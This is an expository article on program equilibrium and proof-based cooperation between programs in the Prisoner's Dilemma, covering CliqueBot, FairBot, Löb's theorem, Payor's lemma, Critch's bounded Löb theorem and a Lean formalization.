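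Conitzer and Oesterheld also credit Ariel Rubinstein, who included the copy test in a 1998 book. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) say in *Program equilibrium* that Howard introduced the concept and Tennenholtz formalized it, although McAfee's paper is four years older than Howard's.

Tennenholtz's paper gave the idea its name, program equilibrium, and a general theory. He traces the idea to John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC computer, in which a program is both instructions for a machine to carry out and a file for it to read. CliqueBot depends on both roles. Tennenholtz had in mind software that acts for people on the internet, such as eBay's automatic bidders. In his example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, two programmers each decide whether to open some of their private disk space to the public.

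Kalai and colleagues replaced programs with *commitment devices*. A device is anything that selects a player's action in response to the other player's device, such as a lawyer, a contract or a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. It has to respond to the other player's device rather than their action, because rules that respond to actions can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, they can't both keep their promises. In 1971, Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote the BASIC program) studied players who respond to each other's actions, and he needed an infinite hierarchy of responses to avoid such contradictions.

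Kalai and colleagues also require commitment to be voluntary, so each player can turn down the devices and choose C or D privately. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium in the two-for-one game, because CliqueBot defects against anyone who opts out, so opting out earns at most 1.

### Which payoffs programs can sustain

Two players who submit the same text can use it to carry out almost any agreement. Tennenholtz's program for the general case contains an agreed strategy and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, each program plays its part of the agreement. If one player's text differs, the other programs play the punishment for that player.

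Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs in program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them with some choice of strategies, including randomized ones. They are individually rational if each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Game theorists call this kind of result a *folk theorem* because similar results about repeated games were widely known in the field before anyone published them.

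In the two-for-one game, the worst Bob can do to Alice is defect, and she can then get 1 by defecting too. So each player can hold the other to 1 but no lower. To see which payoffs this allows, suppose Alice cooperates with probability x and Bob, independently, with probability y. Their expected payoffs are

Alice: 1 − x + 2y

Bob: 1 − y + 2x

Alice gets at least 1 if y is at least x/2, and Bob gets at least 1 if x is at least y/2. The players can therefore sustain any arrangement in which each cooperates at least half as often as the other. The resulting payoffs fill a four-sided region with these corners:

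| Alice cooperates with probability | Bob cooperates with probability | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2.5 |

Some of these equilibria are very unequal. In one, player 1 averages 2.5 and player 2 averages 1. Both players submit the same program, which can treat them differently because Tennenholtz's programs can refer to the number of the player who submitted them. If the two texts match, player 1's copy tosses a fair coin to choose between C and D, and player 2's copy outputs C. If the texts differ, the program outputs D. Bob, as player 2, gets 2 half the time and 0 half the time, for an average of 1. He can't get more by submitting a different program, because player 1's program would then output D.

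The players can't sustain (C,D) or (D,C), because whoever gets 0 could submit DefectBot instead, which earns at least 1 against every program.

According to Kalai and colleagues, commitment devices and repeated play support the same set of payoffs. Grim trigger needs a high enough chance of another round, because it punishes a defection only in later rounds. Programs that read each other can punish in the same round, so it doesn't matter whether the players will meet again.

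The copy test for mutual cooperation involves no randomness, but the general theorems do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that the theorems differ in where the randomness enters. In Tennenholtz's model, a program outputs probabilities for C and D, and each player's action is drawn separately from them. He considers only players who choose their programs without randomizing. In the model of Kalai and colleagues, the devices are deterministic, but the players can choose between them at random.

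If the players can randomize, they can coordinate their actions without a mediator. Each player picks a random number between 0 and 1 and submits it as part of their device. The devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to select a cell of the payoff table. If Alice picks her number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random whatever number Bob picks, so neither player can bias the draw alone.

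This doesn't change the payoffs available in the two-for-one game, because the region above already includes every average of the four cells that gives each player at least 1. It does matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, where tossing a coin to decide who defects gives each player 5 on average. If the players randomize independently, the best equal payoffs they can reach are about 3.67 each, when both cooperate with probability 2/3. Kalai and colleagues give an example from a different game, where the corresponding figures are 5 and 3⅛.

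The folk theorem shows what Alice and Bob could agree on, but not how they would come to agree. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They are unlikely to choose the same contract without talking, but it becomes fairly easy if they can talk, even without making binding promises.

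### A comment is enough to break it

Suppose Alice and Bob agree to submit CliqueBot, but Bob adds a comment to his copy, a note for human readers that doesn't change what the program does. The texts no longer match, so both programs output D, and each player gets 1 instead of 2. Critch points out that the same thing happens if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python.

LaVictoire and colleagues observe that McAfee's and Howard's programs would have failed in this way, defecting against each other even though both authors had the same idea and wanted the same result. They describe a world full of such programs as "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

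Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which the two programs' texts would probably differ however carefully the players worked. Two charitable funds use open-source AI systems to decide how to spend their money. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting climate change at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. It doesn't care about the other fund's town. If both spend a dollar on the climate, each gets 4, and if both spend it at home, each gets 3. If only one spends at home, it gets 5 and the other gets 2. These are the two-for-one payoffs with 2 added to each. Each system might need code specific to its own fund's causes, in which case a copy test would make both defect.

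The other equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem have the same weakness, because they also depend on matching the programs' text. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call them "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Testing whether two programs behave alike would be better, but no program can do this correctly for every pair of programs in a general-purpose language.

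Alice could instead give her program a list of approved texts. She should approve only programs that would cooperate with hers, but those programs may have lists of their own. Her list is part of her program's text, so adding a newcomer changes that text, and any program that lists only the old version will defect against the new one. She and Bob could avoid this by designing their programs together, but the list was supposed to make such planning unnecessary. LaVictoire and colleagues object that two programs with lists can cooperate only if their creators explicitly anticipated each other.

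A general rule can cover more programs than a list. The economist Mikio Nakayama defines a "kinship-recognizing program", which recognizes programs similar to itself as well as exact copies. He uses a recursion theorem to prove that such programs exist. If the rule ignored comments and spacing, for example, Bob's program would count as similar despite its comment. Someone still has to decide in advance what counts as similar, and a program that uses a different definition may not qualify.

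### Why not just run the other program?

It seems more natural for Alice's program, A, to run Bob's program, B, with A's text as input and then copy whatever B outputs. This works well enough against CooperateBot, where A outputs C, and DefectBot, where A outputs D. It doesn't require the texts to match, so differences in comments or programming language no longer matter.

If Bob submits the same kind of program, Alice's program computes A(B) by running B(A), which runs A(B) again, and so on. Each run starts another before it can output anything, so neither program ever chooses an action unless something breaks the chain, such as a random chance of stopping.

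One could also look for a pair of actions consistent with both programs' rules, without running the programs. Van der Hoek and colleagues make a proposal of this kind, but Barasz and colleagues object that there may be several consistent pairs or none. If both programs copy each other, (C,C) and (D,D) are equally consistent. If Alice's program copies Bob's and Bob's does the opposite of Alice's, no pair is consistent.

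A program can sometimes prove what another program will do from its source code, without running it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots seem at first to be stuck, like two programs that run each other, because neither will cooperate without proof that the other will.

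## How can two programs that each wait for proof of the other's cooperation both cooperate?

FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues define it, outputs C if there is a proof that the other program outputs C against it, and D otherwise. It refers to its own text by quining, as CliqueBot does. Against CooperateBot it outputs C, because a short proof from CooperateBot's code shows that it always cooperates. Against DefectBot there is no such proof, so FairBot outputs D. (A real program has to stop searching at some point. For now, suppose that FairBot finds a proof whenever one exists, however long.)

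If Alice and Bob both submit FairBot, most people expect both programs to defect. Critch first asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks. After five minutes discussing it in small groups, about 95 percent predicted that the search for a proof would fail and the program would defect. These polls were informal, but the error is clearly a natural one.

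The usual reason for expecting both programs to defect was an infinite regress. To prove that Bob's program cooperates, it seems necessary to prove that it finds a proof that Alice's cooperates, which means proving that Alice's finds a proof that Bob's cooperates, and so on. A proof can't be infinitely long, so there would be no proof and both programs would defect. One might also think that either outcome is consistent with the code, so perhaps neither is provable and both programs defect by default.

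Both programs cooperate because there is a finite proof that they do. The proof uses a theorem about provability that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, and it doesn't retrace either program's search.

### What "provable" means here

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof mechanically, so it can look for one by generating every possible text in order and checking each. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers.

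PA can also express claims about programs and proofs, because Gödel numbers encode texts as numbers. "PA contains a proof of P" then becomes a claim about numbers, which PA may or may not be able to prove. Logicians write this claim as □P. With an arrow for "if … then", the box obeys three rules:

1. If PA proves P, then PA proves □P. PA can check a proof that it contains.
2. PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). A proof that P implies Q and a proof of P combine into a proof of Q.
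3. PA proves □P → □□P. This is the first rule again, as a statement inside PA.

The list does not include □P → P, "if P is provable, then P". We may believe this for every P, because we trust PA to prove only true things. But Löb's theorem severely limits when PA can prove it:

> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Inference, a review of science, calls the result surprising because □P → P is true for every P if PA's axioms are sound, yet PA can prove it only when it can also prove P itself. Critch illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Showing in PA that the hypothesis is true if PA can prove it would be as hard as proving the hypothesis, even though it sounds like a modest first step.

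Taking P to be "0 = 1" gives a better-known result, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Since 0 = 1 is false, □P → P then amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it proves 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

Löb's theorem gives a way to prove things, although it sounds like a limitation. Critch's *Open technical problem* (2022) paraphrases it this way: if people believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, they will believe the prophecy. FairBot's code makes its opponent's cooperation part of such a prophecy.

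### Proving Löb's theorem

The proof depends on a self-referential sentence, Ψ:

> If this sentence is provable, then P.

The diagonal lemma guarantees that arithmetic contains such a sentence. More exactly, there is a Ψ for which PA proves that Ψ and □Ψ → P are equivalent. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* starts from the same sentence and the same three rules. Assume that PA proves □P → P. Then PA proves each of these lines:

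1. Ψ → (□Ψ → P). This is one half of the equivalence: if Ψ holds, so does what it asserts.
2. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P). PA proves line 1, so by rules 1 and 2, a proof of Ψ would give a proof of what Ψ asserts.
3. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P). Rule 2 distributes the box over the arrow inside the brackets.
4. □Ψ → □□Ψ. This is rule 3: if Ψ is provable, then it is provable that Ψ is provable.
5. □Ψ → □P. Line 4 supplies the condition □□Ψ in line 3, so a proof of Ψ would give a proof of P.
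6. □P → P. This is the assumption.
7. □Ψ → P. Lines 5 and 6 together show that if Ψ is provable, then P.
8. Ψ. Line 7 is exactly what Ψ asserts, so the other half of the equivalence gives Ψ.
9. □Ψ. PA has now proved Ψ, so by rule 1 it also proves that Ψ is provable.
10. P. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

Only line 6 uses the assumption. Critch's *Löb's Lemma* separates out the rest of the proof and shows that Ψ is provable exactly when P is.

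This argument doesn't prove every P because it needs line 6, "if P is provable, then P", and PA can't establish that for most unproved sentences. PA can establish it for two FairBots. A comment on that post compares the argument with Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then P" and seems to prove any P at all, such as that the moon is made of cheese. With "true" in place of "provable", line 6 would become "if P is true, then P", which holds for every P.

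### Two FairBots

Suppose that Alice and Bob write their FairBots separately, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "Alice's program cooperates with Bob's" and B the sentence "Bob's program cooperates with Alice's". PA can prove one fact about each program from its code:

□B → A

□A → B

The first means that if there is a proof that Bob's program cooperates, Alice's program cooperates. The second is the same with the programs swapped. Neither requires knowing whether there is such a proof. Barasz and colleagues combine them into what they call a Löbian circle:

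1. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". It can be turned into a proof of A and a proof of B, so □A and □B.
2. From □B it follows that A, and from □A it follows that B.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Alice's program finds a proof that Bob's cooperates, Bob's finds a proof that Alice's cooperates, and both output C. Vladimir Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft, that FairBot cooperates with itself, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce his proof.

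If the two texts are identical, A and B are the same sentence, and the circle reduces to □A → A. PA also proves the reverse, so A is equivalent to the claim that A is provable. The logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether such sentences are provable, and according to Inference, Löb proved his theorem to answer that question. But Barasz and colleagues regard identical texts as a special case that hides how the cooperation works. The proof for two programs doesn't compare their texts, so the comment that stops CliqueBots from cooperating doesn't stop these programs.

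The programs don't have to use the same axioms. Roughly, they can cooperate if both can prove everything provable in some shared system that is strong enough for the argument above. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which one FairBot adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent, the other adds the axiom that PA is consistent, and the two still cooperate.

### Why not mutual defection?

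Whether a proof of cooperation exists is a mathematical fact, and the circle above shows that one does. Mutual defection also seems possible because it would fit both FairBots' rules: if both defected, neither would have a proof that the other cooperates.

The same argument doesn't prove that the programs defect. For that, PA would have to prove that if mutual defection is provable, then both programs defect. The natural argument is that a proof that they defect rules out a proof that they cooperate, so neither program finds the proof it needs. But this assumes that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. The argument for cooperation doesn't need this assumption, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.

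According to Barasz and colleagues, FairBot's positive criterion for action breaks the symmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates and defects if it finds none, whether or not there is a proof that the opponent defects.

### The more generous program defects

Critch and colleagues test this explanation by reversing the rule. Their program CUPOD, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt:

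```
If there is a proof that the other program outputs D against me, output D.
Otherwise, output C.
```

Two CUPODs both defect, although the regress argument implies that they will cooperate because neither will find a proof and both will fall back on C. Let A′ be "Alice's CUPOD defects" and B′ be "Bob's CUPOD defects". From the code, PA proves □B′ → A′ and □A′ → B′, so it proves □(A′ and B′) → (A′ and B′). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that both defect. Each program finds that proof and outputs D.

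This result is, if anything, stranger than the first, because CUPOD looks like the nicer program. If its proofs are sound, it defects only against opponents that really do defect, so it never exploits anyone. FairBot instead ensures that no one exploits it. Critch and colleagues report that many readers expected CUPODs to reach mutual cooperation more easily. But when either program plays against another of its own type, it takes the action triggered by a proof, not its default action.

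Critch and colleagues see a lesson here for human institutions. Two organizations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they open their records to each other while each is ready to defect whenever it confidently predicts that the other will, those predictions could cause both to defect. The researchers suggest that organizations adopt a policy like FairBot's before becoming transparent. This is an analogy, since people don't search for proofs in PA, but it shows how transparency could do harm even between well-meaning parties.

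### How safe is FairBot, and how stable?

FairBot cannot be exploited as long as its proof system is sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true. FairBot outputs C only if there is a proof in that system that its opponent outputs C, so whenever FairBot outputs C, its opponent does too.

A FairBot can be exploited even if its proof system is consistent, because one of its axioms may be false. The FairBot with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent can still cooperate with other FairBots, and its system is consistent, assuming PA is, but the added axiom is false. Suppose its opponent cooperates if PA contains a contradiction and defects otherwise. The opponent will defect, but FairBot can prove from its false axiom that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

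With sound proofs, two FairBots are also a program equilibrium in the two-for-one game. Suppose Alice submits FairBot. Bob's program might do any of three things:

| Bob's program, against FairBot | FairBot's output | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, and PA can prove it | C | 2 |
| Cooperates, but PA can't prove it | D | 0 |
| Defects | D | 1 |

Bob can't get more than 2, and he gets 2 by submitting FairBot. The same is true of Alice, so neither can gain by changing programs.

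The equilibrium is weak, however, because other programs also earn 2. Bob could switch from FairBot to CooperateBot and still earn 2 against Alice's program, but Alice could then earn 3 by switching to DefectBot.

Two FairBots therefore fail Critch's stricter test, which requires that any change of program lower a player's payoff. Two CliqueBots pass it, but this doesn't make them better. Any two programs that tolerate harmless differences in each other's text will fail, since a player can make a harmless change and get the same payoff.

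A more serious complaint is that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, getting 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, to collect the extra unit.

### The search for a more intuitive proof

It is possible to check every line of the proof of Löb's theorem and still not see why the FairBots cooperate. Critch and colleagues concede that the sentence Ψ is abstract and hard to relate to the programs. They list as an open problem whether a proof could do without it by referring to itself as a whole, along these lines:

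1. This proof is a proof of C.
2. Therefore □C.
3. By assumption, □C → C.
4. Therefore C.

(Here C is whatever sentence the proof is meant to establish, such as "both programs cooperate".)

In their example, two institutions sign a document of this form. Each has inspected the other's rules and staff, and each is disposed to cooperate once it knows that the other will. The document's prediction that both will cooperate is correct because both can read it. The document only triggers dispositions the institutions already have. It isn't a contract, because it contains no promise or penalty.

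The difficulty is in the first line. A proof can't check itself by including all its own steps, for the same reason that CliqueBot can't store a complete copy of itself. It has to refer to itself indirectly, which requires much the same machinery as Löb's original proof. *Open technical problem* says that Löb's theorem can be used to construct a self-referential proof of this kind. That shows the idea is coherent, but it doesn't provide an independent proof of the theorem.

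A different approach is to change the programs. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) presents a lemma by James Payor. Let x be the sentence "everyone cooperates". Payor's lemma is:

> If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, a follow-up that Critch posted in March 2023, reads □x → x as a kind of trustworthiness: if the group can prove that it will cooperate, it will. The assumption of the lemma is that the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy in this sense. The proof takes six lines:

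1. x → (□x → x). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x). By rules 1 and 2, if the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. From lines 2 and 3, if the group provably cooperates, it cooperates. So the group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x). PA has just proved line 4, so by rule 1 the group is provably trustworthy.
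6. x. From lines 3 and 5, everyone cooperates.

This argument uses neither Ψ nor rule 3. Critch counts about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that has to prove Löb's theorem first. The self-reference is now in the programs, whose rule mentions x, a claim about what the programs themselves do.

The drawback of this saving is that the lemma applies to programs with a different rule from FairBot's. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, while each of the new programs looks for a proof of □x → x, meaning that if mutual cooperation is provable, then it happens. When every member of a group uses this rule, the assumption in line 3 holds and they all cooperate.

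One reader of Critch's post spotted an apparent flaw in the new rule. In logic, "if □x, then x" counts as true whenever □x is false, so a program that proved there was no proof of mutual cooperation would satisfy its condition and cooperate when it should defect. Against DefectBot, for instance, x is false, so □x → x is true as long as PA is consistent. But PA can't prove this conditional, by Gödel's theorem, so the program never finds a proof and defects. Löb's theorem gives the same protection against other opponents. The theorem is therefore still needed to show that the new program is safe, even though it isn't needed to show that the program cooperates with its own kind.

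Payor's follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, includes a simple case with no circular reasoning. Bob submits FairBot. Alice submits a program that cooperates if it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, Bob's program cooperates". That statement describes how FairBot behaves, so Alice's program can prove it by reading Bob's code, and it cooperates. Bob's program can use the same reasoning to prove that Alice's cooperates, so it cooperates too. Alice's program doesn't have to predict what Bob's will conclude about it, because it only has to prove what Bob's would do if the cooperation of Alice's program were provable.

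Payor had hoped to get beyond Löb's theorem, but later conceded in a comment that the core of his constructions "really does echo" it. His lemma's more lasting advantage may be that it assumes so little about the box. Demski's *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025) argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on exactly which proof system each player uses, especially when the programs choose among many possible actions, and that it handles uncertainty badly. He thinks Payor's lemma is a better candidate for players that have probabilities instead of proofs. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* claims to provide a probabilistic version, but its author later called the framing somewhat confused.

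All these arguments, including Payor's, take □ to mean that a proof exists, however long. But Alice's and Bob's computers have to stop searching eventually, and neither program can use a proof that is too long to find.

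## Does this still work when the programs have limited computing power?

FairBot, as described so far, outputs D when no proof of its opponent's cooperation exists. A real program can't discover by searching that no proof exists. Against DefectBot there is no proof to find, so the program would search forever and never output anything. To defect, it would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a computation will ever finish.

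According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, some readers objected to the original result for this reason. They doubted that all of it would carry over to finite computations.

The obvious repair is to limit the search. FairBot(k) follows this rule:

```
If there is a proof of at most k characters that the other program
outputs C against me, output C.
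Otherwise, output D.
```

Only finitely many texts have k characters or fewer, so the search always ends. FairBot(k) is still unexploitable for every k. But it isn't obvious that two of these programs cooperate with each other. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't limit its length, so the proof they need might be longer than k characters.

Some limits on proof length are too low. Critch and colleagues give the example of a CUPOD that can only search for proofs of up to 10 characters, playing against DefectBot. No proof that DefectBot defects is that short, so CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and defects. Two FairBots with a limit of 10 both defect, because neither can prove in 10 characters that the other cooperates.

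Raising the limit k doesn't guarantee that FairBot will find the proof it needs, because k is part of FairBot's source code. A higher limit makes a different program that has to prove a different statement, and the length of that proof might grow as fast as the limit. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch says that without this complication he could probably have cited earlier work by the logician Pavel Pudlák and finished quickly.

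### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Write □[n] P for "P has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "FairBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself", and let f(k) be a length limit that depends on k. Critch calls his result the parametric bounded Löb theorem. With ⊢ for "the proof system proves", it is:

> If ⊢ for all k > k₁, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k),
>
> then, for some k₂, ⊢ for all k > k₂, p(k).

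Suppose the system can prove that, for all large k, a short enough proof of p(k) would make p(k) true. Then the system can prove p(k) for all large k. The theorem is "parametric" because it covers a family of statements, one for each k.

The limit f(k) must be at least about log k, because any proof of p(k) has to mention k, and writing k takes about log k digits. The limit must also leave room for the system to check proofs about its own proofs. The system can write out a verification of any n-character proof in at most e(n) characters, where e is called the *proof-expansion function*.

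Critch and colleagues assume that e is linear, meaning that verifying a proof takes at most some constant e* times its length. Then f(k) only needs to grow faster than log k. If e grows faster than linearly, f(k) has to outgrow e(c·log k), where c is a constant. For FairBot, where f(k) = k, any polynomial e grows slowly enough. An exponential e may not, since 2^(c·log₂ k) equals kᶜ, which is more than k whenever c is above 1.

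### Keeping count of the characters

The proof follows the earlier proof of Löb's theorem, with a limit attached to every box. To see how the lengths fit together, take f(k) = k and a linear e. The self-referential sentence also needs a limit of its own, somewhere between log k and k. The square root of k will do, so let Ψ(k) be:

> If this sentence has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k).

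The argument then runs as follows, where c is a constant that may differ from line to line.

1. Suppose Ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters.
2. What Ψ(k) asserts then has a proof of at most √k + c·log k characters.
3. Verifying the proof in line 1 takes at most e*·√k characters. The result is a proof that Ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters.
4. Lines 2 and 3 combine into a proof of p(k), with at most √k + e*·√k + c·log k characters.
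5. When k is large, this total is less than k. So p(k) has a proof within the limit, and by the assumption of the theorem, p(k) is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 show that if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k). That is exactly what Ψ(k) asserts, so the system has proved Ψ(k) for all large k.
7. The proof in line 6 is a single text of fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only c·log k characters, so for large k the result fits within √k characters.
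8. Ψ(k) therefore has a short enough proof, and p(k) follows.

The lengths matter in lines 5 and 7, because line 5 requires √k to be well below k and line 7 requires √k to be well above log k. Both conditions hold once k is large enough. For example, if e* were 100, the square-root terms in line 5 would total 101·√k, which is less than k when k is above 10,201.

Taking p(k) to be "0 = 1" gives a bounded version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as MIRI also points out. A consistent system of this kind can't give a single proof that, for every large k, it has no proof of a contradiction in f(k) characters or fewer. It can still prove this for any particular k by checking every text up to that length.

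### Two FairBots with the same limit

Let p(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)", and let f(k) = k. The system can prove from FairBot's code that □[k] p(k) → p(k) for every k, because FairBot(k) cooperates whenever p(k) has a proof of at most k characters. By the theorem, the system proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

This general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k requires writing that value into it. Doubling k adds one binary digit to the value but doubles the length allowed for the proof. So for every large enough k, the proof fits within the limit, both programs find a proof, and each player gets 2.

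Swapping C and D in this argument shows that two CUPODs with a large enough limit defect, as they do without a limit. Both surprising results still hold for programs that always stop.

### Two programs written differently

The proof so far is about two copies of one program. Critch's second theorem covers programs that different people wrote, and its main condition is called *G-fairness*. Let A(k) be a program with a limit k, and let G be an increasing function that gives the program some extra room when its opponent's text is long. A is G-fair if the system can prove, for every k and every opponent, that

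□[k + G(length of opponent)] (opponent cooperates with A(k)) → A(k) cooperates with opponent

A G-fair program cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a short enough proof. The definition doesn't restrict what the program does otherwise. CooperateBot is G-fair because it always cooperates. CliqueBot isn't G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot, whose cooperation is very easy to prove. A FairBot that searches up to the extended limit is both G-fair and unexploitable.

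The extra room is necessary when the two limits are very different. Suppose Alice's limit is a million characters, and Bob's is a number with two million digits. Bob's limit is part of his program's text, so Alice's program couldn't even write out the statement it needs to prove. With the extra room, her program can search through longer proofs when the opponent's program is longer. G has to grow fast enough to cover verifying proofs that mention the opponent's text. If e is linear, G must grow faster than the length of that text, so G(ℓ) = ℓ² is enough.

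The robust cooperation theorem applies when G grows this fast and e doesn't grow too fast for the limit k. For any two G-fair programs A and B, there is a threshold r such that A(m) and B(n) cooperate whenever m and n are both above r. The limits needn't be equal, so Alice and Bob can choose theirs separately. As in the unbounded case, differences in programming language or comments don't matter, as long as both programs' proof systems can reproduce the shared argument.

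Critch posted these results in February 2016 and revised them several times that year. He published the journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019), in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. It presents the same two results, a bounded Löb theorem and a theorem about robust cooperation, but puts more emphasis on existing software, such as theorem provers and formal verification tools. Its version of the theorem allows e to be any increasing computable function. The linear e in the calculation above is a special case that Critch and colleagues adopted in 2022, on the grounds that realistic systems can check a proof in time proportional to its length.

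Neither version extends the whole unbounded theory to programs with limited computing power. In 2021, two years after the journal article, Barasz and colleagues wrote in a note added to their paper that bounded analogues of its results "have yet to be proved". Their paper covers a large family of programs, including some that run several searches or reason about what an opponent would do against someone else. Critch's theorems cover FairBot and other programs that respond to a proof of cooperation in the same simple way.

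### Adding chance

Critch and colleagues test whether cooperation based on proofs survives a little uncertainty, using a probabilistic FairBot with a second parameter, q. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q, and otherwise it defects.

The same theorem applies, with p(k) as "this program cooperates with its copy with probability at least q". A short proof of that statement would make it true, so for large k both programs find a proof. Each then defects with probability 1 − q. The probability that at least one of them defects is at most 2(1 − q), so they both cooperate with probability at least

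1 − 2(1 − q) = 2q − 1

If q is 0.9, this is 0.8. If the programs' random draws are independent, the probability is q², or 0.81.

In the two-for-one game, each player's expected payoff is 1 + q whether or not the draws are independent, because the gain from a player's own defection and the loss from the other's add up. With q = 0.9, the uncertainty lowers each player's expected payoff from 2 to 1.9. The players also lose their guarantee against exploitation, since one program may draw C while the other draws D.

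The uncertainty here is limited to the programs' random actions. The programs still reason with certainty about each other's probabilities, using complete source code and formal proofs.

### Could anyone run it?

A search that always ends may still take far too long. The sample code in Critch and colleagues' paper tries every text in alphabetical order, using Python's 100 printable characters. There are 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, texts of 50 characters. A computer that checked a billion billion per second would need about 10⁸² seconds to try them all, and a useful proof about two programs is much longer than 50 characters. The search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and critics of the approach have called this growth potentially prohibitive.

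Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the programs search for proofs. If each program tries the proof of mutual cooperation first, both cooperate in a fraction of a second. The researchers conjecture that two FairBots could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer with existing proof software, and they list this as an open problem.

The reply works best when Alice and Bob have coordinated to some extent. The exact proof depends on how both programs are written, so a proof stored in advance may not fit an unfamiliar opponent, which is a milder form of CliqueBot's problem. A search that adapts the standard argument to new code could handle more opponents but would take longer. Critch and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

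Trying the right proof first doesn't help when there is no proof. Against DefectBot, FairBot(k) has to rule out every text of up to k characters before it defects, whatever order it tries them in. A practical version would need a way to stop searching early, such as when it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If the proof system is sound, no proof of cooperation can exist in that case, so stopping wouldn't change the program's output.

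The theorem establishes that k has to reach some threshold but doesn't give its value. Critch and colleagues list calculating actual proof lengths among their open problems.

### A machine-checked version

Critch's theorem applies to any proof system with certain properties, such as being able to verify its own proofs efficiently. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that one specific system has these properties. Its proofs are written in Lean 4, a language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

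Their system is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for C and one for D, and an axiom that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1. A proof's length is the number of symbols in it. In this system, they prove the bounded Löb theorem and show that two FairBots cooperate with each other whenever k is large enough.

The formalization contains about 159,000 lines of Lean and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. About 96,000 of those lines prove the fact behind line 3 of the calculation above. If a statement has a proof of a given length, the system can prove that such a proof exists, and the length of this second proof is bounded. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the second proof's length grows linearly with the first's. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the theorem.

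It is not enough to estimate the threshold in practice. The argument requires verifying proofs of roughly log k characters within a limit of k. If the effort of verification grew as the 16th power of proof length and all the constants were 1, (log₂ k)¹⁶ would have to be less than k, which fails for every k from 3 to about 3 × 10³². The real effort may be far below this bound, so the real threshold may be far lower too. But the formal proof gives no reason to expect cooperation at any limit that a computer could search blindly.

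AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code over about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, but it can't check that the definitions describe the intended programs. To check that, a reader has to examine the ten definitions on which everything else depends.

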